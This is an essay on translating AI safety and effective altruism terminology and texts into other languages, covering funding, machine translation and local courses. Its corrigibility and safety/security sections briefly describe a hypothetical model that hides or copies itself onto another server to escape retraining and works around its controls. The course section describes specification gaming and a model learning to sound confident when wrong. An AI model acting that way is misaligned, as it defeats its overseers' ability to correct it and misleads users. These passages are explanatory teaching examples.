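Translators can also reuse a word people already know, as Germans do with *Sicherheit*. This makes a new subject sound familiar and respectable, but the word keeps its older meanings. Alternatively, they can coin a term and briefly explain it. A coined term can fit the idea exactly, but nobody will search for it at first, and if two translators coin different terms, readers may think they mean different things.

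Many translators combine these methods. Some translators of effective altruism texts put the English word in brackets after their translation. Others discuss a difficult word with their proofreaders and link to the discussion from a glossary, so the next translator can see which translations they rejected and why.

### Three terms in six languages

| Language | Safety | Alignment | Corrigibility (likely candidates) |
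|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 安全 *anquan*: safety or security | 对齐 *duiqi*: lining up | 可纠正性 *ke jiuzheng xing*: ability to be corrected |
| Japanese | 安全性 *anzensei*: safeness; also the borrowed *sēfuti* | アラインメント *arainmento*: borrowed | 修正可能性 *shūsei kanōsei*: possibility of correction |
| German | *Sicherheit*: safety, security or certainty | *Alignment*: borrowed; also *Ausrichtung*: orientation | *Korrigierbarkeit*: correctability |
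| French | *sécurité* or *sûreté*: safety or security, depending on the industry | *alignement*: lining up | *corrigibilité*: correctability |
| Spanish | *seguridad*: safety, security or certainty | *alineación* or *alineamiento*: lining up | *corregibilidad*: correctability |
| Russian | безопасность *bezopasnost*: safety or security | выравнивание *vyravnivanie*: levelling; also согласование *soglasovanie*: bringing into agreement | исправимость *ispravimost*: fixability |

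The translations of "safety" and "alignment" are all in use. "Corrigibility" barely appears in laws or official reports, and no one seems to have recorded a settled word for it in any of these languages, so the last column lists what a translator would probably try first.

### One word for safety and security

Roughly speaking, English speakers use "safety" for protection from accidents and "security" for protection from attacks. Zhao (2026), in *此安全非彼安全* (the English title is *Not All anquan Is the Same*), borrows a version of this distinction from the researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety concerns the harm a system might do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings might do to the system. A self-driving car that misjudges a wet road has a safety problem, while one whose software a stranger can rewrite has a security problem, which may well lead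 to a safety problem.

Safety and security are both *anquan* in Chinese, *Sicherheit* in German, *seguridad* in Spanish and *bezopasnost* in Russian. People who need to distinguish them usually add a qualifier. In Spanish, the International Atomic Energy Agency writes *seguridad tecnológica* for nuclear safety and *seguridad física* for nuclear security. German engineers often just use the English words.

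French has two words that can translate "safety", but different industries use them in opposite ways. In nuclear power, *sûreté* means preventing accidents and *sécurité* means protecting against sabotage. In aviation, *sécurité* means preventing accidents and *sûreté* means keeping out bombs and hijackers. Officials who deal with AI have tended to choose *sécurité*. Canada's AI Safety Institute, for example, is called the *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle* in French.

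Britain provided a good test of these words in February 2025, when it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and put national security and criminal misuse at the center of its mission. In the United States, the Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) warned that this might be a dangerous narrowing of focus. Readers of other languages might not have noticed that anything had changed, because the most obvious translations come out like this:

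| Language | "AI Safety Institute" | "AI Security Institute" |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | AI *anquan* institute | AI *anquan* institute |
| German | *Institut für KI-Sicherheit* | *Institut für KI-Sicherheit* |
| Spanish | *Instituto de Seguridad de la IA* | *Instituto de Seguridad de la IA* |
| Russian | *Institut bezopasnosti II* | *Institut bezopasnosti II* |
| French, following Canada | *Institut de la sécurité de l'IA* | *Institut de la sécurité de l'IA* |
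| Japanese | AI *sēfuti* institute | AI *sekyuriti* institute |

Only the Japanese versions of the old and new names differ, because they borrow the English words "safety" and "security". Japan's own institute also uses *sēfuti* in its name. A French translator could use *sûreté* for the old name and *sécurité* for the new one, but a reader from the airline industry would take *sûreté* to mean security and *sécurité* to mean safety.

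The Center for AI Policy wrote that English is one of the few languages that distinguish safety from security. That claim seems too strong. Vietnamese has *an toàn* for safety and *an ninh* for security, though speakers also use *an toàn* for information security.

Zhao proposes that Chinese scientists keep *anquan* for safety and use *anbao* for security. Diplomats already use *anbao* for protecting people and buildings, and it combines easily with other words. Zhao rejects *anfang* because it makes people think of burglar alarms and security cameras, and *baomixing* because it covers only confidentiality. Laws, standards and degree programs already use *anquan* for security, so Zhao would leave official names alone and use *anbao* only in new papers, textbooks and glossaries, with the English in brackets at first mention. If *anbao* doesn't help people communicate, Zhao expects it to fall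 out of use.

The proposal suits cars better than it suits the narrow sense of AI safety. Zhao describes safety risks as coming from failures and design flaws rather than from an adversary with goals. But many AI safety researchers worry about a model that has goals of its own and works around its controls. If such a model copied itself to an outside server, the harm would come from the system itself, as in a safety problem, but engineers would have to defend against the model as they would against a hacker.

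People also differ on which problems count as safety and which as security. According to Sixth Tone, an English-language news outlet in Shanghai, AI safety concerns human control over AI, while AI security includes both cybersecurity and "content security". A Chinese chatbot that gives a forbidden answer about politics could therefore have a security problem without anyone attacking it. Two writers could both use *anbao* and still disagree about which problems it covers.

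### Aligned to what?

English speakers often call a system "aligned" without saying what it is aligned with. They may mean the instructions a user typed, what the user wanted, what the company that built the system intended, or what would be good for humanity. These can conflict, as when a user asks a chatbot for something the company has forbidden.

French grammar makes the target of alignment harder to omit. The French version of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, refers to *l'alignement sur l'intention humaine*, literally "alignment on human intent" (European Union, 2024). In French, a government that "aligns itself on" Washington follows Washington's lead, so the phrase also makes it fairly clear that AI should adapt to human intent. German *Ausrichtung* also usually takes a target.

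"Alignment" is translated into Chinese as *duiqi*, a word readers know from the menu command that lines text up with a margin. Office workers also use it for getting colleagues to agree on a plan. Both uses help readers understand the term, because both involve aligning something with something else. Chinese writers often specify what the alignment is with, as in *jiazhi duiqi* ("value alignment"), though this doesn't specify whose values.

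The Japanese loanword *arainmento* is harder to interpret than the Chinese *duiqi*. Drivers may know it from wheel alignment, but it has few other familiar uses. Writers also spell it in two ways, *arainmento* and *araimento*, so a search for one may miss pages that use the other, whereas Germans who borrow "Alignment" keep the English spelling. However, a reader who has never seen *arainmento* will probably look for a definition, while someone who half understands *duiqi* may not.

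The remaining options have smaller problems. Spanish *alineación* also means a football team's lineup, and swapping two of its letters gives *alienación*, "alienation". Russian *vyravnivanie* is the word builders use for levelling an uneven surface. *Soglasovanie* is closer to "agreement", but Russians also use it for getting official approval for a document, so *soglasovanie* of an AI system could sound like a licensing procedure.

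### Why "correctable" isn't enough

Suppose engineers tell two AI models that they plan to retrain them tomorrow. The first model keeps working, and the second hides a copy of itself on another server. With enough effort, the engineers could find the copy and retrain both models. Both are therefore correctable, but only the first is corrigible, because it didn't resist.

No ordinary word for "correctable", including *Korrigierbarkeit* and *ke jiuzheng xing*, conveys everything "corrigibility" means. These words apply to anything people can correct, even a spreadsheet, while corrigibility concerns what a system does when people try to correct it. Nate Soares and colleagues, who introduced the term in a 2015 paper, wrote that a corrigible system should not resist correction, or deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair safety measures such as a shutdown button, or at least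 report that they have broken, and make sure people can still correct any new systems it builds.

The English word "corrigible" also only hints at the right meaning. Dictionaries define it as "capable of being corrected", and English speakers get the hint from its opposite, since an incorrigible child is one who won't change. French *incorrigible*, Spanish *incorregible* and Russian *neispravimyi* work in much the same way, so the calques in those languages carry a similar hint. Germans call such a child *unverbesserlich*, "unimprovable", which has no visible connection with the calque *Korrigierbarkeit*.

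Warmer translations of "corrigibility" tend to imply too much. German *Korrekturbereitschaft*, "readiness to be corrected", suggests a cooperative attitude. French *docilité* sounds like general obedience, but a corrigible system could refuse to help with a crime and still let its operators shut it down. It seems better to use an imperfect noun and explain it the first time with a phrase such as "does not resist correction or shutdown", which is easy to say in all six languages.

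### A name for longtermism

The German effective altruism community discussed the translation of "longtermism" in unusual detail. A translator offered €50 on the EA Forum for the best German word, and a reader offered another €200 for an especially promising idea. The suggestions included *Langzeitismus*, roughly "long-time-ism", and *Zukunftsschutz*, "protection of the future". One person asked why everything has to have a translation.

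The translator then paid people in Germany to rate the candidates and kept 32 answers. *Zukunftsschutz* scored 4.4 out of 6 as a name for the view, compared with 4.0 for "Longtermism". A fictional *Zukunftsschützerin* (a woman who protects the future) scored 4.6, compared with 3.9 for a *Longtermistin*. The respondents averaged 3.97 when asked whether it would be better to keep the English name, slightly above the neutral point of 3.5. But with 32 people and a standard deviation of 1.49, the plausible range for that average is about 3.4 to 4.5, so they may have had no preference.

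The question was also biased towards *Zukunftsschutz*, because it described the view as giving more priority to the *Schutz* (protection) of future generations. The translator accepted this criticism. Other German speakers objected that *Zukunftsschutz* sounds like *Klimaschutz* (climate protection) and would suit a protest banner. It also names an activity, whereas longtermism is a view about what matters.

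Others pointed out that German philosophers had written about *Zukunftsethik*, the ethics of the future, for decades. Hans Jonas argued for a duty to ensure that humanity continues to exist, and Dieter Birnbacher introduced *Langzeitverantwortung*, "long-term responsibility". These terms would have connected longtermism to existing German work. But each comes with its own moral theory. Jonas, for example, wanted humanity to survive but did not ask for the best possible future.

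The translator kept the English word "Longtermism", partly because journalists were already using it. *Frank R's Shortform* had pointed to a *Spiegel* column whose headline was a question about whether "Longtermism" was a rescue or a danger. If the translation had used a different word, readers who searched for "Longtermism" would have found only the criticism.

One Chinese translation of "existential risk", *shengcun weiji* (生存危机), differs by a single character from *shenghua weiji* (生化危机), the Chinese title of the zombie video game series *Resident Evil*. The resemblance makes the phrase harder to take seriously. *Shengcun weiji* also means "survival crisis", which suggests that the danger has already arrived. *Shengcun fengxian*, "survival risk", avoids both problems.

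### What official translations settle

EU laws have equal force in all 24 official languages, so a French court doesn't have to treat the English text of the AI Act as the original, and the translators' choices carry some weight. The French phrase *alignement sur l'intention humaine* now has official standing, though only in a recital, an introductory paragraph that helps interpret a law but isn't binding by itself.

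The translators didn't separate safety from security. In English, the European Union's *Recital 110* mentions "public health and safety" and then "public and economic security", and the French version uses *sécurité* for both. The German version, which the European Union (2024) published at the same time, uses *Sicherheit* in product safety, public security and information security alike. A few neighboring phrases moved further:

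| English | French, put back into English | German, put back into English |
|---|---|---|
| adversarial testing | *essais contradictoires*: tests with both sides heard, to a lawyer | *Angriffstests*: attack tests |
| accidental model leakage | *fuites accidentelles du modèle*: accidental leaks of the model | *unbeabsichtigter Modelldatenverlust*: unintended loss of model data |
| operational security measures | *mesures de sécurité opérationnelle*: operational security or safety measures | *Betriebssicherheitsmaßnahmen*: usually, operational safety measures |
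| codes of practice | *codes de bonne pratique*: codes of good practice | *Praxisleitfäden*: practical guides; also *Verhaltenskodizes*: codes of conduct |

In adversarial testing, people try to make a model misbehave. Translating "adversarial" as *contradictoire* could mislead French lawyers, who use the word for a procedure in which each side can respond to the other. They might imagine a company and a regulator examining the model together. The German *Angriffstests* ("attack tests") is much clearer. But the German for "accidental model leakage" could suggest that a company has lost its model, when the danger is that somebody else has obtained it.

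The German translators mostly used *Praxisleitfäden* for "codes of practice", but in one recital they used *Verhaltenskodizes* ("codes of conduct"). Elsewhere, the Act uses "codes of conduct" for separate, voluntary codes that mainly concern systems outside its high-risk category. A German reader could reasonably think the recital was about those.

Chinese official usage is also inconsistent. Zhao points to three car standards that use *xinxi anquan*, "information security", where their English titles have "cybersecurity", though Chinese laws and other standards call cybersecurity *wangluo anquan*. The *AI Safety Governance Framework (V1.0)*, from China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, has "safety" in its English title and puts equal emphasis on "development and security" in its first principle, but the Chinese word is *anquan* in both places. Some English-speaking analysts write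 "safety/security" when they can't tell which one a Chinese text means.

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, which a panel of experts from many countries wrote for governments, was easier to translate in one respect because its plain wording left translators much less to invent. The French summary calls general-purpose models *modèles d'IA à usage général*, the same phrase as in the French text of the AI Act. Where researchers would say "interpretability", the summary mentions techniques for explaining why a model produces a given result.

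### A definition there and back

Full definitions usually survive translation better than single words. Take this one: "Alignment means making an AI system pursue the goals or values its designers or users intend." A reasonable German version would be:

> Alignment bedeutet, ein KI-System dazu zu bringen, die Ziele oder Werte zu verfolgen, die seine Entwickler oder Nutzer beabsichtigen.

And a reasonable Chinese one:

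> 对齐是指使人工智能系统追求其设计者或使用者所期望的目标或价值观。

Translated back as literally as possible, with the main shifts in bold, they become:

- From German: "Alignment means **getting** an AI system to pursue the goals or values that its **developers** or users intend."
- From Chinese: "**Lining up** means causing an AI system to pursue the **goal or goals**, or the **outlook on values**, that its designers or users **hope for**."

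The German *dazu bringen* ("getting") suggests overcoming reluctance, which "making" also does to some extent. "Developers" deliberately replaces "designers", because many Germans associate *Designer* with how things look. Neither change alters the definition much.

The Chinese version is further from the English. Chinese nouns don't normally mark the plural, so a reader can't tell whether the system has one goal or several. *Qiwang* (期望) means to hope for or expect, and people can hope for things they never intended a system to do. A translator could use *yitu*, "intention", instead, though this would make the sentence slightly heavier. *Jiazhiguan* (价值观), the ordinary word for a person's values, also appears in the Communist Party's phrase "core socialist values". Some Chinese readers may think of that phrase when they read that an AI system should have the right values.

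### Has a translated term misled anyone?

There seems to be no documented case of the choice of a term misleading an AI safety researcher, reviewer or negotiator. The closest candidate involves a pledge that 17 Chinese technology companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. Its Chinese title referred to AI *anquan*, and the English version to "AI safety and security". Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, saw in it a "strong similarity" between Chinese and international thinking about safeguards against catastrophic risks.

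The China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) argues that Western readers like Singer imagined an agreement that did not exist. Ten of the signatories had contributed to standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. The standards list 31 risks, beginning with violations of core socialist values, such as "undermining national unity", and require a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. On this view, the companies had promised to protect the state from unwelcome speech as well as people from dangerous AI.

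That may be right about the pledge, but it doesn't show that a translation misled anyone. The English version also mentioned security, so readers had some warning. Singer is also alert to such differences. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) examined China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, whose English name puts safety before development. Its Chinese name puts development first and describes the body as a research network. The disagreement over the pledge is mostly about what the Chinese government considers dangerous, and separate words for safety and security wouldn't settle it.

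Zhao gives a hypothetical example of another misunderstanding. The makers of a self-driving car say they have dealt with every dangerous situation they identified, but an attacker could still install a false software update that changes how the car perceives its surroundings. If the documents call this an *anquan* problem, reviewers might check only whether the list of dangerous situations was complete, not how the makers protect updates. This could easily happen, although a competent reviewer would probably ask about updates whatever the documents called the problem.

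In the German survey, respondents read a short description of longtermism and summarized it in their own words before rating the names, and quite a few thought it was about protecting the environment. They had misread the description rather than a translated term, but the same exercise would work for testing translations such as *duiqi* or *Korrigierbarkeit*. A translator could ask 20 people to explain a new word before adding it to a glossary.

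## Should the field's texts be translated or written afresh?

Once a group has chosen its terms, it must still decide whether to translate the English texts or write its own. Effective altruists have argued about this since at least 2018. Most of the evidence is their testimony about introductions to effective altruism, which cover AI risk as one topic among several. Hardly anyone has published figures on how many people read the translations or the new texts.

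### The case for waiting

In *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages* (2018), Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, worried mainly about "lock in". Websites and news articles about a movement stay online for years, and first impressions are hard to change. Even in English, many people still believed 80,000 Hours was mainly about earning to give (taking a well-paid job to donate), although it had said many times that this usually wasn't the best option.

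Todd also thought the ideas were hard to translate. The first Chinese name for effective altruism implied great self-sacrifice, sounded foreign and resembled a political ideology. An author writing for Chinese readers might quote Mozi, who taught universal concern for all people around 400 BC, instead of the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. Examples about donating to Africa wouldn't work well, because few Chinese donors give abroad. Some of the English texts were also out of date. *Doing Good Better*, a popular introduction to the movement, concentrated on charity and global health, while Todd and his colleagues had come to consider catastrophic risks more urgent.

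He proposed that organizers first look for a few people who knew both the movement and the local culture, and talk to them in person. A community of about 100 could then draft texts and test them on people its members knew before publishing anything. He thought translating into French was relatively safe, though probably still worth delaying. He advised waiting longest for Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Arabic, and saw government censorship as an added risk in China.

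### Does the first version stick?

The German-speaking countries offer the best evidence that it can. Someone who had worked on effective altruism's early expansion there agreed with Todd. *Doing Good Better* and Singer's book on the movement had come out in German while most of the advanced material stayed in English, and years later it was still hard to persuade people that the movement did more than donate to charity. Newspapers kept quoting Singer's views on infanticide. But journalists asked mainly about donations even when the people they interviewed had up-to-date views, and a better translation would not have stopped them.

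David Moss, another commenter, objected that most of Todd's case was against mass publicity. The small-group leaders he knew wanted something their members could read and had no plan to broadcast it. Someone who picks up an outdated idea from a book can drop it after a good discussion, but newspaper readers rarely get one. The next version of the ideas will also go out of date, so waiting means going several years without a text to get a somewhat better one. Todd answered that in practice, people who translate texts do share them widely.

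In China, meeting people in person may be no safer than publishing. One commenter, a Chinese national living in the West who broadly agreed with Todd, warned that the government watches recruitment by foreign movements. About ten years earlier, missionary friends had told the commenter that police monitored their activities and sometimes harassed them.

A group can also lose its founders by waiting. An organizer of the Czech group pointed out that its core members could have done machine-learning research, founded a startup or gone into finance. They might well have left if they had been asked to hold back and build connections for a few years. The Czech group used the press for a very short message, translated a few articles, and relied on conferences for the rest. Todd replied that the group had partly followed his advice, since several founders already knew the English-speaking movement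 well. He later conceded that he might have been too negative about smaller countries with similar cultures, but he still wanted a capable native-speaking team before anyone invested heavily.

### A paper is easier to replace than a reputation

Hardly any of this applies to technical papers. Suppose a researcher in Hanoi translates a paper on catching language models that deceive their users. The equations and code stay the same. Readers expect the results to age, and they can see the date at the top. A badly chosen term might stick, as the trouble with "corrigibility" suggests, but a footnote can limit the damage. The stronger objection is that few people need the translation, because someone who could build on the work probably reads English papers already.

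A clumsy first version can do much more damage to a movement's public message. Readers want to know who is speaking, what these people want from them and who pays for it, and a poor first answer can hurt a local group's reputation for years. Long essays about AI risk fall in between. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of rapid AI progress, makes technical claims that a later edition can correct, but it also gives readers an impression of the people who worry about AI risk.

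### What silence costs

The simplest reply to Todd is that most people don't read English easily. This matters less for AI safety than for a mass movement, since technical researchers usually know some English, but the earlier figures on reading times suggest that even fluent non-native readers take longer to read it. Someone who knows many well-educated Dutch people reported that they found it a chore to finish a whole book in English.

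*Non-English language effective altruism*, an early forum discussion, quotes Pablo Stafforini, who was considering outreach in Spanish but worried that the people most receptive to effective altruism would already speak English as a second language. A Brazilian member of the movement later offered some support for this, reporting that most of the Brazilian members this person knew had found the ideas in the original English, often while studying abroad, and that the Portuguese material had mainly helped them connect afterwards.

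That observation is weaker evidence than it sounds. Suppose 1,000 Brazilians would take to the subject if they came across it, and 100 of them read English comfortably. If plentiful English material reaches 30 of those 100, and a thin Portuguese selection reaches 10 of the other 900, three-quarters of the members will have found the ideas in English. Yet nearly all the people still missing would be among the 900 who don't read English comfortably. But they might struggle to find work in a field that hires in English, so the Brazilian member may still be right that translation recruits few researchers.

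Another reply is that other people will present the ideas if the field doesn't, as newspaper critics of longtermism did in Germany. Critics may be right, but readers should be able to check the criticism against the original argument.

Local writers also need source texts they can read. *Starting a Spanish language AI safety newsletter* (2026) reports that there was very little rigorous material in Spanish and that many of the basic texts had no official translation. The newsletter's writer managed by reading in English and explaining the ideas in their own conversational Spanish, which someone with weaker English couldn't have done.

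### The German project

The translator who surveyed Germans about a name for longtermism ran one of the best-documented projects. Open Philanthropy funded the work, which took about ten hours a week for three months in 2022, or roughly 130 hours. The translator doesn't seem to have published the total cost.

The project began with three introductions to longtermism and went on to articles about AI, pandemics and nuclear war. Choosing what to translate was one way of adapting the message. For climate change, the translator passed over 80,000 Hours' article, which ranks the problem below other long-term risks, because it seemed more likely to put Germans off than to attract them.

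Proofreading took the most time. A professional with no background in the life sciences handled the article on pandemics, and the project's leader had to rewrite most of it. Eight essays from *The Most Important Century*, a series about transformative AI, still needed proofreading when the leader reported on the project that September. The leader recommended paying professionals instead of relying on volunteers, and giving several candidates a short test before hiring. The leader also came to think that Germans should write introductory texts themselves and save translation for more scientific ones.

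None of the translations was online yet, so we can learn from the project how much work translation takes, but not what effect it has. A quick check of search data had been discouraging, because hardly anyone searched for the German equivalents of "doing good with your career" or "most important problems". The project's leader hadn't checked "AI risk", and no readership figures seem to have come out since.

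### Forty grants and what came after

Rose and Waldmann (2022) announced Open Philanthropy's translation program in *Open Phil is seeking bilingual people to help translate web content*. They argued that someone who translates a good essay into French achieves a fraction of what its author did, with much less work, and can pick the one essay in a hundred that turned out best. They shared Todd's caution about languages with difficult politics, but saw no reason to keep delaying translations into French, Spanish or Japanese.

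In a small pilot in Portuguese, one grader who didn't know who had done each translation rated effective altruists and professional translators about equally. When a team translating into Russian tested applicants on a sample passage, Google Translate made fewer mistakes than 80% of them. Most readers didn't notice an error if the Russian read smoothly. The team eventually hired two translators from the effective altruist and rationalist communities.

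By November 2023 the funder had made around 40 grants totaling about $950,000, an average of about $24,000 each. Most went to people working part-time on one language. According to an update that month to Rose and Waldmann's announcement, the funder's team was too small to manage so many small grants and would now look for people who could spend at least half a year full-time hiring translators and checking their work.

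By April 2025 the total had reached about $1,766,000, according to Open Philanthropy's *Funding for effective altruism related translation projects*. If that includes the earlier grants, the remaining $816,000 or so presumably went mostly to larger projects. The recipients included national effective altruism groups in France, Germany, Norway, Japan and Vietnam, and individuals working in 13 languages. Those languages included Hindi but not Chinese. In 2022 a reader had complained that the funder's list of priorities had no Indian language. Since becoming Coefficient Giving, the funder does not seem to have published a later total or an evaluation of the program.

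One reader had suggested evaluating it by delaying grants for some randomly chosen languages by a year or two. Rose declined because the drawbacks of a delay were too great and the result would be very noisy, with only a handful of languages, each changing for its own reasons. Both points are fair, but it would have been easy to count visitors and the people who later joined a course.

The most visible translations probably come from Tlön, an organization that Stafforini now directs despite his early doubts. In March 2025 it launched Altruismo Eficaz, a Spanish library of over 650,000 words with an audio version of every page. Tlön also lists libraries in Italian, Japanese, Korean and Turkish, with Arabic, Chinese, French and Serbian in preparation. Ten months after the Spanish launch, the newsletter's writer still found little rigorous AI safety content in Spanish. Either the library holds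 too little on the subject or the writer didn't find enough of it there. Rose and Waldmann had warned that translations don't reach readers automatically.

### Books

Publishers can solve some of that distribution problem. Argo, a respected Czech house, chose to publish *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's 2020 book on existential risk, and hired a literary translator who had never heard of effective altruism. The process took 20 months, ending in May 2022. Two AI safety researchers commented on the translation, and a co-founder of the Czech effective altruism association proofread it. The translator found three mistakes in the English original. Some Czech readers buy whatever Argo publishes, and the association couldn't have reached them by posting the text itself. By contrast, a reader looking for an unofficial Spanish translation of the book found only a dead link.

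*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025) argues that superhuman AI would kill everyone. The English edition came out on September 16, 2025, and became a New York Times bestseller. Before publication, MIRI asked for help with eight other languages, including Korean, Vietnamese and Bulgarian. The publishers' deals covered the book, which is about 60,000 words long, but MIRI also planned an online supplement of 150,000 to 300,000 words and warned that it might not be available in some languages. Sales figures for the book's translated editions don't seem to be public.

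### A translation beside a local text

A Spanish text about technical AI safety on Altruismo Eficaz opens with three clear sentences on what the research is for. According to these sentences, AI will transform society within decades and could bring great benefits, but "we" also see a considerable risk, and technical solutions that keep AI systems from behaving dangerously are a promising way to reduce it. The Spanish is easy to follow, but a reader in Bogotá may not know who "we" refers to.

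AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by contrast, tells readers where an organization they may already know stands in the argument. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Berlin, says that it takes long-term risks seriously but objects when "superintelligence" gets outsized attention while today's models already need urgent governance. It also finds weaknesses in how longtermism and effective altruism deal with AI's social and political effects. The two texts have different purposes and audiences, so comparing them can't show which kind persuades more people. A student deciding whether to study model behavior would get more from the first text, and a legislator's assistant would probably get more from AlgorithmWatch's.

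Localization is a compromise that adapts examples, institutions and references as well as words. One English introduction to effective altruism compares the roughly $8 billion the United States spends each year on preventing pandemics with the roughly $280 billion it spends on counterterrorism. German budget figures would mean more to a German reader than these amounts converted to euros. A German editor also has to decide whether to address readers with the formal *Sie* or the informal *du*, and either can bring complaints.

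Writing afresh allows much more freedom than translating. *New Spanish-language book on "classical EA"* describes a book whose supporters hope it will serve groups across the Spanish-speaking world and encourage people to write others in their own languages. Todd also preferred original work and suggested imagining what MacAskill would have written had he been Chinese. Moss saw a tension in this, because someone who fears that *Doing Good Better* will mislead people should be even more nervous about a stranger's version. A local author with access to good translations could at least check the original argument before changing it.

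### When translation costs almost nothing

Machine translation has changed the prices dramatically:

| Project | Price | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| German edition of Singer's *The Life You Can Save* | €26,000 | Translation, free ebook and audiobook |
| Videos by the YouTube channel Kurzgesagt | €2,413,800 over two years | New videos, plus translation of existing ones |
| Leanpub's machine translation | From $349 per language | A book of up to 200,000 words |

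The first two figures come from Open Philanthropy's grant page for the book and its *Kurzgesagt* page. The third comes from Leanpub's advertisement for its own service, *Your Book. In Any Language*. The sums are for different things, but the gap is still very large. At Leanpub's rate, 650,000 words would cost a little over $1,100.

*Why haven't we auto-translated all AI alignment content* describes using Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, to translate articles into Dutch. A colleague fluent in Dutch found some problems but thought the result was basically fine. A reader worried that translation tends to garble subtleties such as warnings that an obvious solution won't work, which even native speakers overlook. The reader proposed a harder test in a language less similar to English, with people who speak no English and so can't guess what a strange sentence originally said. MIRI refused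 to rely on machine translation alone for its supplement because its staff couldn't check whether they agreed with hundreds of pages in languages they didn't read.

Cheap translation weakens Todd's argument about outdated texts. When the English changes, a group can replace the translation the same day, whereas the German project's leader would have needed to find another proofreader. Forum software can also translate posts as they arrive, and in September 2026 users of Discourse's *Content localization* were discussing how to make it follow a glossary. But Todd said lock-in also came from newspaper articles and from what readers remembered, and correcting a web page doesn't change either of those.

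His advice to wait holds up less well today than his warning. In 2018, a group in São Paulo could delay the Portuguese version of an essay. Today any reader can get one in a minute, and a journalist can quote it. The group can still choose which version to check, sign and send to people. It could also print the date of the English original at the top, so that anyone who finds the page in three years knows to look for a newer version.

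## Do courses in local languages bring people into the field?

Courses outside the Bay Area and London have brought some people into AI safety, but it's hard to tell how much the teaching language mattered. Organizers usually report attendance and participants' later careers, often without saying which language the course used. Most of these figures are the organizers' own estimates, and some come from fundraising appeals. The best evidence on the effect of language is a Swedish experiment with a programming course.

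### More than translated readings

An organizer who has every reading in Spanish still needs someone to lead the discussion in Spanish, which may be hard for someone who learned the subject in English. One low-effort option is to teach in the local language and leave the readings in English. The Software Sustainability Institute's *Open source AI/ML guided drug discovery workshop* describes a Latin American course taught entirely in Spanish by Spanish-speaking teachers, with written materials in English. This would suit AI safety now, because participants can machine-translate readings at home much more easily than a live discussion.

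Adapting a course to local law and employers takes more work than translating it. AIS Collab Germany, which runs weekly discussion groups for beginners, planned to add readings on governance in Germany and the EU. In France, students also needed local internships, which French readings wouldn't have provided. Many of the best students on an accredited AI safety course there wanted to intern at home but couldn't find anything in the field, according to *Introducing EffiSciences’ AI Safety Unit*, a 2023 account by Dana, Ségerie and Berthet of their nonprofit's first year of teaching.

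### One week of a course, adapted

In spring 2026, MIT AI Alignment, a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ran an eight-week introductory course. One week covered "outer alignment", the question of whether the goal designers give a system matches what they want from it. If they choose the reward badly, the system may score well in a way nobody intended, which researchers call specification gaming.

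The week also covered reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and training then favors answers that the second model scores highly. If people tend to prefer confident answers, the first model may learn to sound confident even when it is wrong.

A group in Buenos Aires and another in Paris might adapt the week like this:

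| Part of the week | Buenos Aires | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday example | A delivery app pays riders for punctuality, so some mark orders as delivered while still on the way | A school wants a high pass rate in the *baccalauréat*, so it encourages weak pupils to leave before the exam |
| Term for "specification gaming" | *explotar la especificación*, with the English in brackets | *détourner la spécification*, with the English in brackets |
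| RLHF exercise | Choose between chatbot answers that use *vos* and *tú* for "you" | Choose between answers that use *tu* and *vous* |
| Legal question | What does Argentine consumer law say about a chatbot that flatters people into a bad purchase? | What does the EU's AI Act require of the model's developer? |
| Guest | A local professor who supervises theses | A researcher who can offer an internship in France |
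| Last half hour | Explain the abstract of a recent English paper in Spanish, then write its author a question in English | The same, starting in French |

The choice between *vos* and *tú* illustrates the point about RLHF well, because raters in Madrid would probably choose differently from raters in Buenos Aires, and the model would learn its raters' preferences. The delivery riders are a riskier example because they know they are cheating, whereas a model can find a loophole in training without intending anything. The discussion leader would have to explain this difference.

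The timetable may need to change too. The MIT course sets no work outside its meetings, so participants presumably read during them. In a group with mixed levels of English, slower readers would either hold up the others or start the discussion before they had finished reading.

### Six programs

Dana and colleagues tried several formats with French students. Their ten-day ML4Good camps taught programming and machine learning for about seven hours a day at first, with talks and readings on safety in the evenings. The first two camps were probably in French, since the organizers later argued for holding camps in English. The Turing Seminar, an accredited course of ten two-hour sessions, ran at three leading institutions. They also condensed the seminar into a single day, with slides in French.

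Of the 36 people who attended the camps, 16 became "highly involved" in AI safety, compared with three of about 150 at two educational hackathons. The hackathons cost around €12,000. The same organization ran both in the same country, so the format seems to matter a great deal, although people willing to give up ten days for a camp were probably keener from the start. CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, which grew out of this work, says the camps have been repeated about a dozen times worldwide.

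The Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub has taken eight groups through BlueDot's course and run four similar courses of its own. AI Safety México held a weekend hackathon in Mérida, Guadalajara and online in June 2026, with judges from Mexican research centers. Many participants arrived expecting to build a product, so mentors had to explain how a research project differs from one, which they would have had to do in any language.

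ENAIS, the European Network for AI Safety, advertised a course entirely in Spanish. It ran online in February and March 2026, with discussion leaders from Mexico and Spain, and welcomed Spanish speakers of any level. It would be the most useful case here if enrolment figures or results were public, but none seem to be.

The figures for Buenos Aires come from BAISH's *Help the Argentinian AI Safety community grow*, a 2026 funding appeal.

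| Program | Language | People | Cost | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First two ML4Good camps, France | Probably French; material adapted from English courses | 36 | About €900 each | 16 "highly involved" |
| Turing Seminar, France | Not stated; material adapted from an English course | 40 | Not stated | 5 seeking further training, 2 planning to teach it |
| AIS Collab Germany, two rounds | Not stated | 123 took part, 68 finished | 9–10 hours of organizers' time per person who finished | About a quarter of respondents planned a career in the field |
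| BAISH courses, Argentina | English readings; discussion language not stated | Over 80 | $15,000 in BlueDot grants for in-person courses | 5 members in full-time jobs and 20 in fellowships or training |
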